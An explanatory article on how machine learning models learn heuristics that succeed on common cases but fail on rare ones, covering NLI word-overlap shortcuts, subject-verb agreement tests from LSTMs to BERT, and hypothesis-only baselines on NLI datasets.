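# Heuristic generalisation failures in machine learning: why models do well on common cases and fail on rare ones

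## How a model can score well with a rule that fails on rare cases

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following instructions written by a programmer. It sometimes learns a rule that gives the right answer on most examples of a task and the wrong answer on the rest. The model can then score well on a standard test, because the rule works on most of the test examples, but fail on the unusual ones. Researchers have documented this pattern in object recognition, medical imaging and language processing.

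Uneven performance has persisted through several generations of models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts of evidence published before December 2025, describes the abilities of leading systems as "jagged" because they score above 90% on undergraduate-level exam questions but still fail at some basic tasks. Not every such failure comes from a rule that works only on common cases, and identifying the ones that do requires tests designed for that purpose.

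### Training sets, test sets and benchmarks

Researchers usually start with a single collection of examples, each with its correct answer, or label, and divide it at random into a training set and a test set. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs mostly match the labels in the training set. The test set is not used in training. The model's accuracy is the share of test examples it answers correctly after training.

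Because the division is random, the two sets contain nearly the same mix of common and rare cases, and a test of this kind is called an in-distribution test. It catches overfitting, in which a model reproduces the labels of its training examples but errs on new examples of the same sort. It can miss a rule that works only on common cases. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, classify the rules a model might learn by which tests they pass. An overfitted rule fails the in-distribution test, while a "shortcut", their word for a rule that works only under familiar conditions, passes it but fails on data that differ systematically from the training set.

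A benchmark is a test that many research groups use to compare their models. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, credits benchmarks with much of the field's progress. It also notes that the ranking of models on one image dataset has tended to hold on others, while the accuracy figures change from dataset to dataset, even between similar ones. Benchmark results are therefore more reliable for comparing models than for estimating what share of such problems a model will solve.

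Developers train many current models in two stages. In pretraining, they expose the model to an enormous and varied body of text, images or sound, from which it learns broad information and general patterns. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set of examples for a specific task. A hospital, for instance, might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Pretraining makes it harder to tell whether a test is in-distribution, because much of the pretraining data comes from the web and testers often cannot find out how many similar items it contained.

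### Heuristics, supporting cases and contradicting cases

Much of the research on this problem uses a task called natural language inference, or NLI. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must determine whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, give this pair:

- Premise: The judge was paid by the actor.
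- Hypothesis: The actor paid the judge.

The premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that if the first sentence is true, so is the second. One way to reach that answer is to work out who paid whom in each sentence and compare. Another is to answer "entails" whenever every content word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Both methods give the correct label here, but only the first remains correct if the premise changes to "The actor was paid by the judge" and the hypothesis stays the same. The words still overlap, so the word-matching method wrongly answers "entails" again.

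Word matching is a heuristic, which in this field means a decision rule that gives the right answer on most examples of a task but is not the rule that defines the task. Examples the heuristic gets right, such as the original judge-and-actor pair, are called supporting cases, and those it gets wrong are contradicting cases, which are usually rare in the training data. Both labels depend on the heuristic, so a pair that contradicts word matching may support another rule. Terms vary between research groups. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026), for example, uses "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting" for nearly the same distinction.

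A heuristic usually relies on a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the data but isn't inherent to the task. Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so a model can label many cow pictures correctly by detecting grass, but it will miss a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues retell a medical example in which a model that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans had learned to recognise which hospital produced each scan, partly from a metal token visible in the image. It combined this with each hospital's rate of pneumonia to make reasonably good predictions, but it did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals outside the training data.

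McCoy and colleagues introduced their test of word-matching rules with an example from image recognition. A network that recognises monkeys well in ordinary surroundings may label a monkey holding a guitar as a human, because guitars in the training pictures appear with humans. The example comes from *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), in which a guitar was superimposed on a photograph of a monkey in the jungle. The network labelled the monkey as a human and the guitar as a bird. It also labelled the monkey as a human when a motorbike was added instead. Wang and colleagues were more cautious about the cause than McCoy and colleagues. They wrote that the network "presumably" made these mistakes because it had been trained on images of people with instruments and birds in jungles, but never on a monkey with a guitar. This explanation is plausible,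 but they offered the pictures only as illustrations and did not test it by, say, retraining the network on monkeys with guitars. A few altered photographs cannot establish the cause.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in artificial pictures whose contents they controlled. In the training set, every star was at the top right or bottom left and every moon at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these data, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or position. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between object and position, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, which showed that it had been using position. More test pictures with the original arrangement could not have revealed this, because all three rules give the same answers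 on them.

### How an average hides a failure

In the star-and-moon example the original test contained no contradicting cases at all. Ordinary test sets contain some, and simple arithmetic shows why a few of them barely affect the score. Divide the test set into groups that do not overlap. Then

overall accuracy = Σ (share of group *g* in the test × accuracy on group *g*),

where the sum runs over all the groups. With two groups, supporting and contradicting cases, and a share *p* of supporting cases, this becomes

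*A* = *p* × *a*(supporting) + (1 − *p*) × *a*(contradicting).

In a hypothetical example, two models are tested on 1,000 items, 95% of which are supporting cases. One model uses only the heuristic. The other uses the rule that defines the task but gets 4% of items wrong, with the same error rate on supporting cases as on the rest.

| Invented model | Supporting cases (950) | Contradicting cases (50) | Whole test (1,000) |
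|---|---|---|---|
| Pure heuristic | 950 right (100%) | 0 right (0%) | 950 right (95%) |
| Real rule, with slips | 912 right (96%) | 48 right (96%) | 960 right (96%) |

The two models' scores differ by one point on the whole test. Chance alone could produce that gap, since the standard error of a score near 95% on 1,000 items is about 0.7 points. On the contradicting cases, the scores differ by 96 points. If the second model made errors on 6% of items instead of 4%, it would score 94% and rank below the model that uses only the heuristic. In general, the heuristic model scores higher whenever the other model's error rate exceeds the share of contradicting cases in the test.

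The formula also gives the minimum accuracy on the contradicting cases for a given overall score. This minimum is (*A* − *p*)/(1 − *p*), which assumes the model answers every supporting case correctly. With *p* at 95%, an overall score of 97% guarantees only 40% on the contradicting cases, and a score of 95% or less guarantees nothing. To learn more, evaluators have to score the two groups separately or change their proportions in the test. On a test made half of contradicting cases, the pure heuristic would drop to 50% while the model with the real rule stayed at 96%. For this reason, researchers build challenge sets, which are test sets with many cases that contradict a named heuristic.

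Real models seldom follow one heuristic without exception, so measured gaps are smaller than the one in the invented example, but they can still be large. The Waterbirds dataset contains pictures of land birds and water birds, most of them shown against their expected background of land or water. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023), a model with standard training scored 97.3% on average but 63.2% on its worst group, water birds on land. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the corresponding figures were 95.6% and 47.2%. Because the average can hide such gaps, studies in this area commonly report the worst group's accuracy beside it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) weights each group in its average by the group's share of the training data, so a rare group has little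 effect on the result.

Scoring a model separately on each group requires someone to know what the groups are. The builders of Waterbirds knew because they had arranged the backgrounds. In medicine, the groups may be unknown until somebody looks for them. Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019) call this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of patients, which did not show in the overall figures. Patients with a rare and dangerous form of a disease can be such a subset.

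### Three explanations of a failure

If a model fails on a case where the heuristic gives the wrong answer, the failure is consistent with the model using that heuristic. But there are at least three possible explanations: the model lacks the correct rule, it has the rule but does not apply it, or the question is faulty.

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, tested two explanations for an error made by BERT, a pretrained language model from Google. After fine-tuning on a large NLI collection, BERT treated "The lawyer saw the actor" as entailing "The actor saw the lawyer". Pretraining may have left BERT without the necessary information about sentence structure. Alternatively, BERT may have had the information, but the fine-tuning examples gave it too little indication that structure matters for inference. In the first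 case, BERT should need many examples of each construction, while in the second, a few examples of one construction should improve performance on others too.

Min and colleagues added up to 1,215 sentence pairs with subject and object swapped to a training set of 297,000 pairs. Accuracy on cases where the rule fails rose from 33% to 83% for sentences with relative clauses, which the added pairs did not target. This suggests that the model already had the information it needed for those sentences but did not use it. Accuracy on passive sentences stayed low, which is better explained by the model lacking the information, so a single model can fail for different reasons on different sentences.

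The distinction has an older form in cognitive science, where Noam Chomsky separated competence, an underlying ability, from performance, the use of that ability on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates it with one student who passes a test by cheating, without knowing the material, and another who knows the material but fails because of anxiety. It argues that language model researchers readily doubt that success proves competence but rarely doubt that failure proves its absence. A competent model can fail for technical reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists several things that can lower a score, including the wording of the prompt, the permitted length of the input and the required form of the answer. A model that has only been pretrained may be unable to reply in the format a test requires, yet still assign a higher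 probability to the correct completion than to the wrong one.

A program that generates test items can easily produce faulty questions. Min and colleagues labelled all their swapped pairs as cases where the premise does not entail the hypothesis, but noted that this is sometimes wrong: if the buyer met the seller, the seller very likely met the buyer. They used these pairs for training, where a few wrong labels did no visible harm. In a test set, a sensible answer to the same pair would be marked wrong. Other questions have no settled answer. Given "The actor was helped by the judge", the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge" could be labelled either false or undetermined. In strict logic it is undetermined, though in conversation the premise suggests that only the judge helped. McCoy and colleagues avoided this difficulty by asking only whether the premise entails the hypothesis.

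Faults in a test can also make a model look better than it is. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, took models that had failed on challenge sets, trained them further on a small number of examples from those sets and tested them again. On a set that added the irrelevant words "and true is true" to each hypothesis, 100 examples were enough for one model to recover more than 90% of its lost accuracy, which suggests a gap in the original training data. On a set with spelling errors, the extra training hardly helped, which suggests a weakness in the model itself. On a third set, which tested numerical reasoning, the model also did well after 100 examples, but its accuracy on the original test fell. This doesn't show that it had learned arithmetic, because Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could score above 80% on that set. For example, about a third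 of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the same label.

### The working sense of "understanding"

Researchers in this area often ask whether a model understands its task, meaning whether its answer depends on the relation that the task is about. For NLI, that relation is whether the truth of the premise guarantees the truth of the hypothesis. For object recognition, it is what the object is, wherever it appears. This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning because it leaves aside consciousness and whether the model reaches its answer as a person would. Philosophers and researchers dispute whether it captures enough of what people mean by understanding.

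Its advantage is that one can test it. If the relation changes and nearly everything else stays the same, the answer should change. The two sentences about who paid whom are an example of what linguists call a minimal pair, two nearly identical examples with different correct answers. The answer should stay the same when only the surroundings change, as when the cow moves from the meadow to the beach. Such tests still depend on a human judgement about which relation counts. People readily agree that stars differ from moons in shape and not in position, but for complex tasks, as Geirhos and colleagues observe, the intended rule is mostly impossible to write down, which is why researchers train models on examples instead.

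## Subject-verb agreement tests, from 2016

Subject-verb agreement is one of the few language tasks with a rule that is easy to state. An English present-tense verb is singular or plural depending on its subject, as in "the key *is* on the table" and "the keys *are* on the table". Researchers also don't need anyone to label the test items, because the verb the writer used is the answer. From 2016, agreement became a standard test of whether a language model follows the structure of a sentence or some simpler rule.

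In most sentences the subject comes just before the verb, so a model can usually pick the right verb form by matching it to the most recent noun. This heuristic fails on "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the most recent noun is "cabinet" but the subject is "keys". Linguists call "cabinet" an agreement attractor, a noun between subject and verb whose number differs from the subject's. In "The keys to the cabinets are on the table", the heuristic gives the right form because the intervening noun is also plural. Looking back a fixed number of words does not solve the problem, since a phrase of any length can separate the subject from the verb. To handle all such sentences, a model has to work out which noun is the verb's subject, which depends on how the phrases are nested.

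### The 2016 experiment

In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) built about 1.35 million problems from Wikipedia sentences. They cut each sentence off just before a present-tense verb and trained a network to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. They used only 9% of the problems for training and kept 90% for testing, because difficult constructions are rare in ordinary text and a small test set would have contained too few of them.

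The network was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), then a common design in language processing, with just 50 hidden units. An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time and after each word updates an internal state, a set of numbers that is its only record of what came before. Learned "gates" control how much of the old state it keeps and how much it overwrites. Nothing in the design marks subjects or phrases, so the network has to learn from examples to keep track of whether the subject is singular or plural as it reads other nouns.

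The model made errors on 0.83% of the test sentences. Linzen and colleagues also trained LSTMs that received only the nouns of each sentence, in order. The version that received common nouns made errors on 4.2% of the sentences, and the version that also received pronouns and names made errors on 4.5%. A model could therefore get about 95% of the cases right from the sequence of nouns alone, without identifying the subject.

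The full network made errors much more often on sentences where the most-recent-noun heuristic fails. An intervening noun of the same number as the subject raised the error rate only from 0.4% to 0.7% for singular subjects and from 1% to 1.4% for plural ones. When the last intervening noun was an attractor, meaning a noun of the opposite number, the rates were 6.5% and 5.4%. The heuristic gets all of those sentences wrong, so the network had clearly learned something better. Even with four attractors and no other intervening nouns, its error rate was only 17.6%, while error rates for the noun-only networks reached 84%.

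The network made more errors on sentences with relative clauses. Among sentences with a single attractor, the error rate was 3.2% without a relative clause and 9.9% with one that began with a word such as "that". It rose to 25% when the writer had left that word out, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are also run-of-the-mill". The network apparently depended on small function words to detect the start of a clause. Consistent with this, one unit held the number of the main subject throughout a phrase such as "of the boys", but reset at the word "that" and switched to the number of the clause's subject. In longer clauses, the unit gradually lost this information.

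Some errors occurred in sentences without attractors. In "The ship that the player drives has a very high speed", the network predicted a plural verb although the sentence contains no plural noun, possibly because "drives" can also be a noun. The network also predicted a plural verb for "5 paragraphs is pretty lengthy", which counted as wrong because the Wikipedia editor had written "is".

### Training on next-word prediction alone

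These networks had received the label "singular" or "plural" with every training sentence. A language model normally gets no such help, since its training consists of predicting the next word in ordinary text. Linzen and colleagues therefore trained another 50-unit LSTM in this way and compared the probabilities it gave to the two forms of the verb. It passed an item such as "the keys to the cabinet" if

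P(are | the keys to the cabinet) > P(is | the keys to the cabinet).

Its overall error rate was 6.78%, about eight times that of the network with labels and worse than the noun-only networks. On the hardest sentences it was wrong more than 50% of the time, which is worse than random guessing, so the attractors were biasing its predictions towards the wrong form.

A network with 50 units might be too small to both predict every word in the language and track subjects. To check this, Linzen and colleagues tested a model from Google with more than a billion weights, which was then the state of the art. A single attractor raised its error rate to 28.5%, only slightly below the small model's 32.6% on the same sentences. With four attractors, it did worse than always answering "singular". Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction was not sufficient for learning this kind of dependency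 and recommended adding more direct grammatical training.

That conclusion held for about two years. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, trained LSTMs only to predict the next word, on 90 million words of Wikipedia text, and tested one on the 2016 sentences. It made far fewer errors than Google's model and almost as few as the network trained with labels. Their networks had at most 650 units per layer, against 8,192 in Google's model, and trained on far less text, so neither size nor the amount of data explains the improvement. Gulordava and colleagues credited careful tuning of the training settings but did not establish which settings mattered. Their result showed that the 2016 failure came from the particular networks tested rather than from next-word prediction in general.

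### Nonsense sentences and constructed pairs

High accuracy on Wikipedia sentences does not by itself show that a model uses sentence structure. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model could choose "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not. Gulordava and colleagues removed such clues by replacing every content word with a random word of the same grammatical type and form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", where the grammar still determines the form of the last verb.

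Accuracy fell from 81.0% on the original sentences to 74.1% on the nonsense ones in English, and from 92.1% to 85.5% in Italian. A simpler model that predicted words from the frequencies of five-word sequences scored only 43.4% on the English nonsense. The LSTMs had therefore learned something about structure beyond short word sequences, though they also made some use of meaning or familiar combinations. The English evidence is thin because it comes from 41 original sentences in two constructions. A few of those sentences were also ambiguous. In "if you have any questions or need", for example, "needs" is also acceptable as a noun.

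Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, got much worse results from nearly the same network. They followed Gulordava and colleagues' settings and trained on the same Wikipedia text, but generated their test sentences from templates, which produced about 350,000 minimal pairs covering agreement and two other grammatical phenomena. Each pair had a grammatical sentence ("The farmer near the parents smiles") and an ungrammatical one ("The farmer near the parents smile"), and the model passed if it assigned the grammatical one the higher probability. The LSTM was right on 94% of the simplest pairs, such as "The author laughs", but on only 57% of those with a prepositional phrase between subject and verb.

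The LSTM's accuracy across an object relative clause, as in "The author that the ministers like laughs", was 50%. Guessing would give the same accuracy, but a breakdown by whether each noun was singular or plural suggests that the model was not guessing. The table below compares its accuracy with the scores that two heuristics would produce.

| Main subject and clause subject | LSTM | Match the most recent noun | Always choose singular |
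|---|---|---|---|
| Both singular ("The author that the minister likes laughs") | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Singular, then plural ("The author that the ministers like laughs") | 51% | 0% | 100% |
| Plural, then singular ("The authors that the minister likes laugh") | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Both plural ("The authors that the ministers like laugh") | 50% | 100% | 0% |

An even mixture of the two heuristics would score 100%, 50%, 0% and 50%, which is close to the LSTM's results. Four scores aren't enough to prove that the network worked this way, but Marvin and Linzen also noted both systematic biases, which the average of 50% concealed, and observed that young children also prefer singular verbs by default.

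Marvin and Linzen thought their sentences were probably harder than those Gulordava and colleagues could find in a small annotated collection. Accuracy also varied with the verb, even in the simplest sentences, from 100% for "is" and "are" to 60% for "swims". A model with a fully abstract agreement rule should do equally well with any verb it can classify as singular or plural.

### From LSTMs to transformers

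By 2019 many researchers had moved from LSTMs to transformers, the design behind BERT and nearly all later language models. At each position in a text, a transformer combines information from other positions, using learned weights that determine how much each one contributes. This mechanism, called attention, replaces the running state that an LSTM updates word by word. A transformer's only direct information about word order is a marker for each word's position. In *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, Goldberg (2019) expected this design to do worse on agreement than an LSTM.

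He gave BERT the sentences from all three earlier studies with the verb hidden, and compared its scores for the two forms of the verb. On the Wikipedia sentences, the smaller version of BERT was right 96% to 97% of the time, whether there were one, two, three or four attractors. On the English nonsense sentences it scored 83%. It also did far better than the LSTM on the template sentences, where its accuracy was close to that of the people Marvin and Linzen had recruited online.

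| Construction | LSTM | BERT, smaller version | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ("The author laughs") | 94% | 100% | 96% |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 57% | 85% | 85% |
| Across a subject relative clause ("The officers that love the skater smile") | 56% | 84% | 88% |
| Across an object relative clause | 50% | 89% | 85% |
| The same, without "that" | 52% | 86% | 82% |

Goldberg warned against comparing BERT's results too closely with those of LSTMs. BERT had trained on more text, and he had to leave out sentences with verbs missing from its vocabulary. BERT also received the words after the verb, which can reveal whether the verb should be singular or plural. In "The boys are students", for example, the last word reveals the number, so he dropped "is" and "are" from the Wikipedia and nonsense sets. The results show that a network without built-in grammar can do well on sentences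 with attractors, but they don't show how much of the improvement over LSTMs came from the transformer design.

*Does BERT agree?* (2019) extended the test to more languages and more kinds of agreement. BERT again did well, though its accuracy fell slightly as the agreeing words moved further apart and as the number of distracting nouns grew. Doing well on agreement did not mean that BERT did well on every task that depends on sentence structure. It still made mistakes on inference pairs in which the subject and object were swapped.

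### Verb frequency

The differences between verbs that Marvin and Linzen noticed raised the possibility that a model might do well on average because it has seen most verbs often, without having learned a general rule. To test this, researchers need to know how often each word occurred in the training text. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) therefore trained their own versions of BERT from scratch on Wikipedia and counted how often each word appeared there.

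They first tested BERT on subjects and verbs that had never occurred together in a training sentence. A model that has only memorised which pairs go together can only guess on these, and would be wrong half the time. BERT's error rate on natural sentences was 8.8% for these pairs and 3.3% for familiar ones. On nonsense sentences, the rates were 17.6% and 15.6%. This is good evidence that BERT had learned something more general than a list of pairs, although familiarity still helped.

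The relative frequency of the two verb forms mattered much more. "Combat" occurs 102 times as often as "combats" in the training text, partly because it is also a noun. BERT chose the wrong form in 2.2% of nonsense sentences when the correct form was at least 16 times as frequent as the wrong one, and in 62.5% when the wrong form was at least 16 times as frequent as the correct one. Choosing the more common form is thus another heuristic, and it gives the wrong verb for "The soldier combats" even though no noun stands between subject and verb.

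The apparent effect of frequency could have come from some other property of the verbs, so Wei and colleagues also trained BERT on text in which they had changed how often particular forms appeared. The errors changed with the frequencies, which shows that frequency was a cause. They then trained small classifiers to read from BERT's internal state whether a verb form was singular or plural. For verbs that were rare overall, the agreement errors could be explained by missing information, as BERT had not learned whether the form was singular or plural. Where one form was much more common than its partner, BERT had learned both the rule and the number of the word but failed to apply them, because a strong prior preference for the common form outweighed them. Researchers later found effects of frequency on tasks outside grammar too.

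In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) tracked agreement errors during training. They used a family of transformers with 14 million to 410 million weights. The developers had trained each model ten times from different random starting points and saved copies at many points during each run. Very early in training, the models nearly always preferred the more frequent verb form, which was "is" for "to be" and the plural for most other verbs. Between about steps 128 and 512, they began to match the verb to the preceding noun. Accuracy on "are" rose sharply when that noun was plural, and accuracy on "is" fell sharply when a plural attractor came before it. Later, performance improved in all conditions.

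The average score hid most of this, because a gain on supporting cases partly cancelled a loss on contradicting ones. Michaelov and Arnett suggest that the models first learned the frequencies of single words, then of pairs of words, then of longer sequences. If so, the models use the most-recent-noun heuristic only until they learn something better. Michaelov and Arnett call their study exploratory, and it covers only English sentences with prepositional phrases. They also leave open whether the models in the final stage use a general rule or ever longer sequences.

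Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, tried to separate these possibilities with invented nouns. A new noun in a text normally comes with clues to its number, such as "this" or "are", and a model could learn from those clues which verbs go with it. Studdiford and Misra took two small models that accept images as well as text, added two new words, a singular and a plural, and showed the models pictures of one imaginary creature or several. The captions were identical apart from the new word, so only the pictures indicated which word was plural. The models could not use an "-s" ending either, because each word entered as a single indivisible unit. Training changed only the models' numerical representations of the two new words.

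They then tested agreement on 2,800 sentence pairs with up to three attractors. Both models scored above chance at every number of attractors, though lower than on real nouns, and their accuracy fell as attractors were added. Their representations of the new singular and plural words had also moved towards those of real singular and plural nouns, respectively. The models had never seen the new words with a singular or plural verb during this training, so remembered word combinations cannot explain the result. They must have connected the number of creatures in a picture with a category of grammatical number they already had. Such a category can therefore exist in a model alongside frequency effects, but the result does not show that the model applies the rule reliably, and it comes from two models of one family in one language.

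### Human attraction errors

People also make agreement errors. In *Broken Agreement* (1991), Kathryn Bock and Carol Miller described how speakers sometimes make a verb agree with a nearby noun instead of the subject, as in "The key to the cabinets were rusty". Readers find that sentence more acceptable than "The key to the cabinet were rusty", which contains the same mistake, and they read its verb faster. The usual explanation is that when readers reach "were", they search their memory for a plural subject, and "cabinets" partly fits.

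English speakers who make this error know the agreement rule, so the same error in a model, or a moderate fall in accuracy when attractors are present, is only weak evidence that the model lacks the rule. People in Marvin and Linzen's study were right on only 82% to 88% of pairs in which a phrase or clause separated subject and verb, so a model that scores 85% on those pairs has done as well as people do. Marvin and Linzen nevertheless saw no reason why a model should not reach 100%.

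People also make agreement errors, but that does not excuse every error a model makes. On sentences like "The authors that the minister likes laugh", the LSTM's accuracy was 18%, while human accuracy was 77%. Even equal error rates would not show that a model processes sentences as people do, because quite different systems can fail equally often. It is more informative to compare which sentences cause the errors. Plural attractors cause people to make many more errors than singular ones do. Linzen and colleagues found only a slight difference of this kind in their LSTM, but a large one in a simpler type of recurrent network.

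von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, made the most detailed comparison of this kind, with eleven transformers of up to 4 billion weights. As a measure of how difficult a model finds a word they used surprisal,

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding words),

which is high for improbable words and tends to rise with human reading time. They computed it for the verbs in sentences from an earlier reading experiment, varying the number of the subject, the number of the distracting noun and whether the verb was correct. In people, attraction appears reliably in only one combination, a singular subject with a plural distractor and an incorrect plural verb.

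For prepositional phrases, such as "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly were designed", all eleven models showed the same effect as people. The plural distractor ("posters") lowered the surprisal of the incorrect verb ("were") by 2.4 bits on average, which made it about five times as probable but still roughly 30 times less probable than the correct verb. A test that only checks which form is more probable would usually count such a sentence as a success and miss the distractor's effect. Most models also showed an effect with plural subjects that people had not shown in the reading experiment.

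In relative clauses such as "The marines who the officer want to promote", the distractor is the noun outside the clause. People show the same pattern as before, but no model reproduced it in full, and the models disagreed with one another. For ten of the eleven, a correct plural verb was easier to predict when the distractor was singular, the opposite of what theories of attraction allow. Von der Malsburg and Padó consider the explanation that human memory retrieves earlier words with limited capacity, while a transformer has access to the whole preceding text. For the cases where models do match people, they also consider a simpler explanation, that the models may have learned to reproduce people's agreement errors from their training text.

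## Tests that remove part of the input, from 2018

An agreement test checks for one heuristic, which a researcher has to think of before building the test. From 2018, researchers working on natural language inference widely used a less specific test that doesn't require guessing the heuristic first. They deleted a supposedly necessary part of every example, trained a new model on the rest and measured how often it still gave the right label.

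For NLI, a hypothesis-only test removes the premise. The label describes a relation between the premise and the hypothesis, so a hypothesis such as "The man is sleeping" has no correct label on its own. A model that receives only hypotheses should do no better than the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common label. If it does better, the wording of the hypotheses must carry information about the labels, and a model can solve part of the dataset without comparing the two sentences. For any task with more than one input, a test that removes some of the inputs is called a partial-input test.

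### Earlier tests on stories and pictures

The idea had precedents in other tasks. In the story cloze task, a model reads the first four sentences of a short story and chooses between two endings. One story is about John, who acts silly at work to impress a girl, and its wrong ending is "John was happy about being rejected." To prevent easy solutions, the designers had the same person write both endings of each pair, so differences in personal style could not reveal the answer. Nine simple baselines scored close to chance.

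Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, trained a simple classifier on the endings alone, using only their length and the short sequences of words and characters in them. It chose the right ending 72.4% of the time, 2.3 points below the best published result. A language model that was given the story scored 67.7%. People had evidently written differently when they had to produce a wrong ending. Wrong endings were slightly shorter, with fewer pronouns and more negative words such as "hates". These differences are visible across thousands of examples, though nobody would notice them by reading the stories one at a time.

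In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives a picture and a question about it. Many questions, such as what colour a banana is, have a likely answer even without the picture. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2017), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, argued that such regularities were easier to learn than the content of images, so models ignored the images and seemed more capable than they were. To counter this, Goyal and colleagues added a second picture for each question. They showed people the question, its answer and 24 images similar to the original, and asked them to pick one for which the question made sense but the answer was wrong. A model that reads only the question gives the same answer for both pictures, so it can be right on at most one of them.

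### Hypothesis-only models on ten datasets

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, applied the test to NLI on a large scale. They removed the premise from the input of InferSent, a competitive NLI model at the time, and trained it separately on ten datasets. The two largest were the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), whose premises are photo captions, and its successor MultiNLI (MNLI), whose premises come from fiction, letters, telephone speech and other genres. The figures below are for the test sets, except for both MNLI baselines, which are for the development set, a separate portion of the data that researchers use to check models during development.

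| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Pairs | Majority label | Hypothesis only | Best published full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Written by crowd workers | 550,000 | 34.3% | 69.0% | 89.3% |
| MNLI | Written by crowd workers | 425,000 | 35.5% | 55.5% | 80.6% |
| SPR | Converted from another dataset | 150,000 | 65.4% | 86.6% | 80.6% |
| FN+ | Converted from another dataset | 150,000 | 57.5% | 61.1% | 80.5% |
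| JOCI | Assembled, then labelled by people | 30,000 | 57.3% | 62.6% | none |
| SciTail | Assembled, then labelled by people | 25,000 | 60.0% | 66.6% | 77.3% |
| SICK | Assembled, then labelled by people | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% | 84.6% |
| MPE | Assembled, then labelled by people | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% | 56.3% |
| ADD-1 | Assembled, then labelled by people | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% | 92.2% |
| DPR | Converted from another dataset | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.5% |

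The hypothesis-only model beat the majority baseline on six of the ten datasets. Its largest gains over that baseline were on SNLI and MNLI, and on SPR it beat the best published model that used both sentences. The four datasets on which it did not beat the baseline are the four smallest. The model may have had too few examples to find a pattern in them, so those results are weak evidence that the datasets contain none.

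The source of this information differed between datasets. In SPR, the task is to decide whether a participant in an event has some property, with hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient". A model can guess from the nouns alone, without the premise, that the first is true and the second false. Poliak and colleagues did not consider this strictly wrong, since it draws on knowledge about the world. In FN+, a program had made each hypothesis by replacing a word of the premise, and bad replacements often broke the grammar, as in "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked samples of 50 sentences by hand and found that 88% of the hypotheses the model had correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it had correctly labelled as not entailed.

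### Giveaway words and how they arose

In SNLI, much of the information was in single words. To find them, Poliak and colleagues calculated how often each label accompanies a word:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word).

The word "sleeping" occurred 108 times, and about 95 of those occurrences (88%) had the label "contradiction". SNLI's three labels are about equally common, so one would expect about 36 if the word and the label were unrelated. "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in contradictions. The label was "neutral" for 93% of the occurrences of "tall" and "entailment" for 90% of those of "instrument".

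Answering "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "sleeping" is a heuristic. It gives the right answer when the premise is "A man is playing the guitar" and the wrong one when the premise is "A man is napping on a bench". The second pair is a contradicting case for the heuristic, although its label is "entailment".

A high score is weaker evidence when the word is rare. "Opposing" scored 1.00 for entailment but occurred only five times. If three equally common labels were assigned at random, about one in 81 words with five occurrences would have the same label every time, and a large dataset contains many words that occur only five times.

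Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, reached similar results at the same time with a simpler classifier that used only single words and pairs of adjacent words. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI and 53.9% of the MNLI test set correctly without the premise. They called the patterns annotation artefacts because they come from how people produced the data, not from the task itself. To explain them, they looked at how crowd workers wrote the examples. Each worker saw a premise and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. Someone who has to do this quickly and repeatedly will probably fall into habits.

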